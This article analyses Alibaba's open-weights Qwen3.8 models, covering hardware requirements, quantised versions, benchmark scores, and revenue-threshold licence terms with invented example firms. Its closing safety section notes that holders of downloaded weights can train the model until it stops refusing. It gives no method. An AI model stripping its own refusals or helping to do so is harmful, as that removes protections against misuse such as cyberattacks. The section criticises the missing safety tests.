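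An individual can run the model, but very slowly. One user in the Hacker News thread estimated that an ordinary computer could run the 16-bit version from two solid-state drives at three or four tokens per minute. The arithmetic is sound. At two bytes each, the 95 billion active parameters take up 190 gigabytes, which must be read for each token. Four tokens per minute therefore requires reading about 13 gigabytes per second, which two fast drives can manage. A 500-word answer would take about three hours, and the model's compulsory reasoning would add to that.

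### Servers that can run it

Storing 2.4 trillion parameters takes 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.2 terabytes at four bits each. The actual files are a little larger, partly because four-bit versions keep some parts of the network at higher precision. vLLM lists how many graphics processors (GPUs) each version needs, allowing about 20% extra memory for the model's working data.

| Version | File size | NVIDIA B300 (268 GB each) | NVIDIA H200 (141 GB each) |
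|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.9 TB | 24 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
| 8-bit | 2.5 TB | 16 GPUs | 32 GPUs |
| 4-bit | 1.45 TB | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs |
| 4-bit, with some experts removed | 1.1 TB | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs |

Kimi K3 has more parameters than Qwen3.8-Max, but its download is less than a third of the size because Moonshot trained it to work at four bits. Alibaba published only 16-bit and 8-bit files, so other companies had to make the four-bit versions. This made Qwen3.8 harder to host than K3 at first, as a user in the thread noted on release day. NVIDIA solved the problem on 27 August by releasing a four-bit version, which scored within two points of the 16-bit original on all six tests, higher on five and lower on one. Most hosts therefore have little reason to buy 24 GPUs instead of eight.

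vLLM tested a four-bit version on eight GB300 GPUs. A single user got 101 tokens per second. With 128 requests at once, each user got 18, but the total work done per GPU, counting both input and output, rose 20-fold. The hardware is therefore far cheaper per token for a host with many customers than for a company that runs the model for a few employees. vLLM also ran the 8-bit version on 12 GPUs the day after the release, and it loaded and wrote text correctly.

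Unsloth's smallest version is 397 gigabytes, 91% smaller than the original, and needs at least 450 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive workstation can provide. The version stores most parameters in about 1.2 bits each by replacing groups of parameters with the nearest entry in a short list of patterns. The list has 256 patterns, compared with 2,048 in Unsloth's standard one-bit format.

Compression this strong changes the model's output. Unsloth was still testing the new formats on Qwen3.8 but gave results from other large models. In those tests, the most likely next token matched the original model's only 66% of the time with the smallest format, compared with 79% for the standard one-bit format. Many of the differences will be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but an agentic task with hundreds of steps will include some that aren't.

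One user in the thread thought the 397-gigabyte file would perform at the level of Claude Opus 4.5 on a machine an ordinary person could buy. Others replied that it was misleading to compare a one-bit version with the full model, and that a smaller model at normal precision would give better results. Their view looks stronger, mainly because Alibaba released such a model two days later.

### Qwen3.8-27B

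Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model that does less than a third as much arithmetic per token as the larger download, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It accepts images, video and documents, and users can turn its reasoning off. In these respects it is closer to the hosted Qwen3.8-Max than the larger download is.

Qwen3.8-27B needs 56 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits and 17 to 19 at four bits, so the four-bit version fits on a Mac with 24 gigabytes. Alibaba says the compressed model runs on a laptop, though eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) cautions that performance depends on the hardware and context length. In *64 posts tagged “qwen”*, Willison (2026) reports that he ran the model on his laptop and that it could interpret the raw weights of another machine-learning model.

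Alibaba's scores show what the extra parameters of the Max model buy.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 21.6 | 56.6 |
| CoWorkBench | 70.7 | 64.6 | 74.8 |
| JobBench | 33.4 | 31.3 | 53.4 |
| IFBench | 79.5 | 79.1 | 82.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| HLE | 30.8 | 41.4 | 43.6 |

A model that fits on a laptop did better than the closed flagship Alibaba was selling in May on the five tests of coding, office work and following instructions. It did worse on the two tests of expert knowledge, trailing by more than ten points on HLE. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can teach a small model how to work through a long task, but storing facts takes parameters. The scores are Alibaba's own, and eWeek warns that the release materials lack a complete comparison under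 equal conditions.

Users clearly prefer the smaller model. On Hugging Face, Unsloth's main compressed version of the 27B model had 5.8 million downloads, while its version of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model had 18,100.

The small model also has the simpler licence, Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence has no revenue limit and lets anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the notices and meet a few formal conditions.

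### The Qwen3.8-Max licence, clause by clause

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B comes under a custom licence, the Qwen3.8-Max License. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares its basic permissions to those of the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence that lets people use, copy, modify and sell software free of charge. The Qwen licence also sets two conditions for large businesses.

The first condition requires a company to credit the model if its use exceeds 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It does not require any payment to Alibaba.

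The second condition requires a business that offers "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" to get a separate licence from Alibaba, possibly for a fee, once its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes this as a way to force hosts to negotiate if they are large enough to threaten Alibaba's own business.

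Alibaba defines both kinds of business in Qwen Community License 1.0, the licence for the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Max licence may differ in detail, but this one is a useful guide to what the terms mean. It defines "model as a service" as giving outsiders access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, parameters or training data. Forkast's summary of the Max licence describes this control as the provider's, which would be an odd test, since every provider has it. Passing requests to a model hosted by someone else doesn't count as model as a service, so a marketplace such as OpenRouter could list the model without becoming a host itself.

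An "AI work assistant" is an independent product mainly for coding or office work. The licence names Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples, so it restricts products that compete with the ones Alibaba sells.

The Max licence exempts internal use, certain single-purpose tools and AI products outside office work and coding, according to eWeek. The Flash-Next text gives a translation tool and a shopping assistant as examples. That text also exempts an assistant that is only a feature of a product with another main purpose. Forkast found no geographic restrictions in the Max licence, despite speculation that it would include some.

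The smaller model, Flash-Next, has the stricter licence. It has no $50 million threshold, so hosts of any size need Alibaba's permission before using the model commercially. This requirement also applies if the host is only an affiliate of the company that wants to use the model.

Companies that download a compressed copy from someone else should also check the original terms. NVIDIA describes its four-bit version as ready for commercial use under NVIDIA's own agreement, and links to Qwen's card only for additional information. A large host would be taking a risk if it assumed that Alibaba's conditions no longer apply.

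### Three invented firms

Suppose a hosting company sells API access to the downloaded model. It earns $30 million from July to December and $25 million from the following January to June, for a total of $55 million. The company needs a separate licence because the $50 million threshold applies to any 12 consecutive months, even if its total for each calendar year is lower. It doesn't have to display the model's name, because it earns only about $5 million a month.

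The second firm makes a translation app with 120 million monthly users and $90 million in annual revenue. It has to name the model because of its user numbers. If translation counts as a single purpose under the Max licence, as it does under the Flash-Next licence, the firm needs no separate licence, however much its revenue grows.

The third case is a bank with $5 billion in revenue whose programmers use the model internally to review code, which is exempt. The bank then starts selling the same coding tool to other banks. If "aggregate revenue" covers the whole business, as Forkast's description suggests, the bank needs a licence before its first sale, but if only revenue from the tool counts, it can wait until sales reach $50 million. The bank would be safer asking Alibaba which reading applies before it starts selling.

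| Firm | Has to name the model | Needs a separate licence |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company, $55 million in 12 months | No | Yes |
| Translation app, 120 million monthly users | Yes | No |
| Bank, internal use | No | No |
| Bank, selling its coding tool | Only above the user or revenue limit | Yes, if all its revenue counts |

### Other companies' terms

Moonshot had introduced similar terms a few weeks earlier with Kimi K3. According to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), a company that sells K3 as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which can claim up to 30% of revenue. If the invented hosting company offered K3 instead of Qwen, it could owe as much as $16.5 million on its $55 million, or $10.5 million if the share applied only to revenue above $20 million.

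凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported on 7 August that Alibaba planned a similar revenue-sharing arrangement and had not settled its percentage. The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026) described the plan the same way. The published descriptions of the final licence mention only a separate agreement. Alibaba's threshold is two and a half times Moonshot's, but a host can't work out in advance what crossing it will cost.

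DeepSeek charges hosts no royalty under either of the licences reported for its models. Forkast's *alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* describes a custom licence that is royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. Willison reported in April that the V4 preview models use the standard MIT licence, so Forkast may have been describing an older DeepSeek model.

| Model | Who is affected | Threshold | Above the threshold |
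|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Hosts, coding and office assistants | $50 million in any 12 months | Separate licence, price not public |
| Kimi K3 | Companies selling it as a service | $20 million a year | Agreement, up to 30% of revenue |
| DeepSeek V4 previews | Nobody | None | No royalty |
| Meta's Llama | Very large companies | 700 million monthly users | Separate licence |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | None | No royalty |

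Alibaba has restricted large users before. An older *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* from Alibaba Cloud required the company's permission for any product with more than 100 million monthly users. The Max licence keeps this threshold but requires only credit, so its terms are milder for popular apps that aren't hosts or work assistants.

### Are the terms reasonable?

The argument for the new licence's terms is that a host that downloads a free model pays for hardware and electricity, while Alibaba also has to recover the cost of training. The host can therefore charge less than Alibaba for the same product. 凤凰网 notes that Alibaba used to charge for models hosted on its cloud and left most use in private data centres free. That works for small models that lead customers to the cloud, but it is a poor way to pay for a flagship. Under the new licence, researchers, small firms and companies using the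 model internally still pay nothing.

The argument against the licence terms is that they restrict the hosts most able to lower prices. Larger hosts have an advantage because a GPU serving 128 requests does 20 times as much work as a GPU serving one, according to vLLM's measurements. NVIDIA says that deploying the model takes "data-center-scale" computing. Companies with that much hardware and traffic are the most likely to earn over $50 million, and a small host can compete freely with Alibaba only until it earns that much.

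eWeek sees the 27B model as a free way in, after which growing companies "inevitably" reach the $50 million limit. This goes too far. A hospital, a game studio or a translation service can grow indefinitely without reaching it, because the limit applies only to hosts and to makers of coding or office assistants.

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is open in a narrower sense than readers in July may have assumed. Its licence excludes particular kinds of business, which the usual definition of open-source software doesn't allow, so the accurate term is "open weights" rather than "open source". The difference hardly matters for checking Alibaba's claims, since a laboratory can download and test the model without asking permission.

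Alibaba may be willing to release a Max model's weights only under such a licence. But it had this protection available in November and still kept Qwen4-Max closed, so it may not have found the protection sufficient.

### Safety documentation

The model card for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B contains 31 rows of capability scores and no safety tests. It doesn't report how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how easily users can talk it out of a refusal, or how much it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also doesn't mention an outside security review like the one Z.ai arranged for GLM-5.3. NVIDIA's card advises anyone deploying the model to add their own safeguards and test the model in the setting where they will use it.

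Outside evidence is thin, and the US agency CAISI had listed no assessment of the model by early December. The only relevant results are second-hand, from a user in the Hacker News thread who described a test in which models looked for publicly reported flaws in real software. Qwen3.8 found 81.3% of them, the same as Claude Opus 5, and an August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro found 87.5%. These percentages fit 13 and 14 flaws out of 16, which is consistent with the user's mention of "one extra vulnerability". A sample of 16 is too small to rank the models. The result does suggest that Qwen3.8 is good at finding bugs, which helps both defenders and attackers, but the test did not measure its safeguards.

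A company that hosts its model can fix some safety problems after release by adding filters, blocking an abusive customer or replacing the model overnight. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 work this way. The company can't apply these fixes to a copy on somebody else's server. Alibaba can delete the files from Hugging Face, but not from the machines of people who have already downloaded them, and those people can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Users in the thread were already discussing "uncensored" versions of other open models. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from the Qwen family, most of them presumably harmless.

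The hardware requirements limit misuse less than they seem to. Few people own eight B300s, but a criminal group could rent them for a day or use a careless hosting provider.

Removing dangerous material before training protects open weights for longer than training a model to refuse, because users can strip out refusals but would have to teach the model a skill it never learned from scratch. Alibaba says it filtered material on offensive hacking out of Qwen4-Max's training data, but has not said whether it did the same for Qwen3.8.
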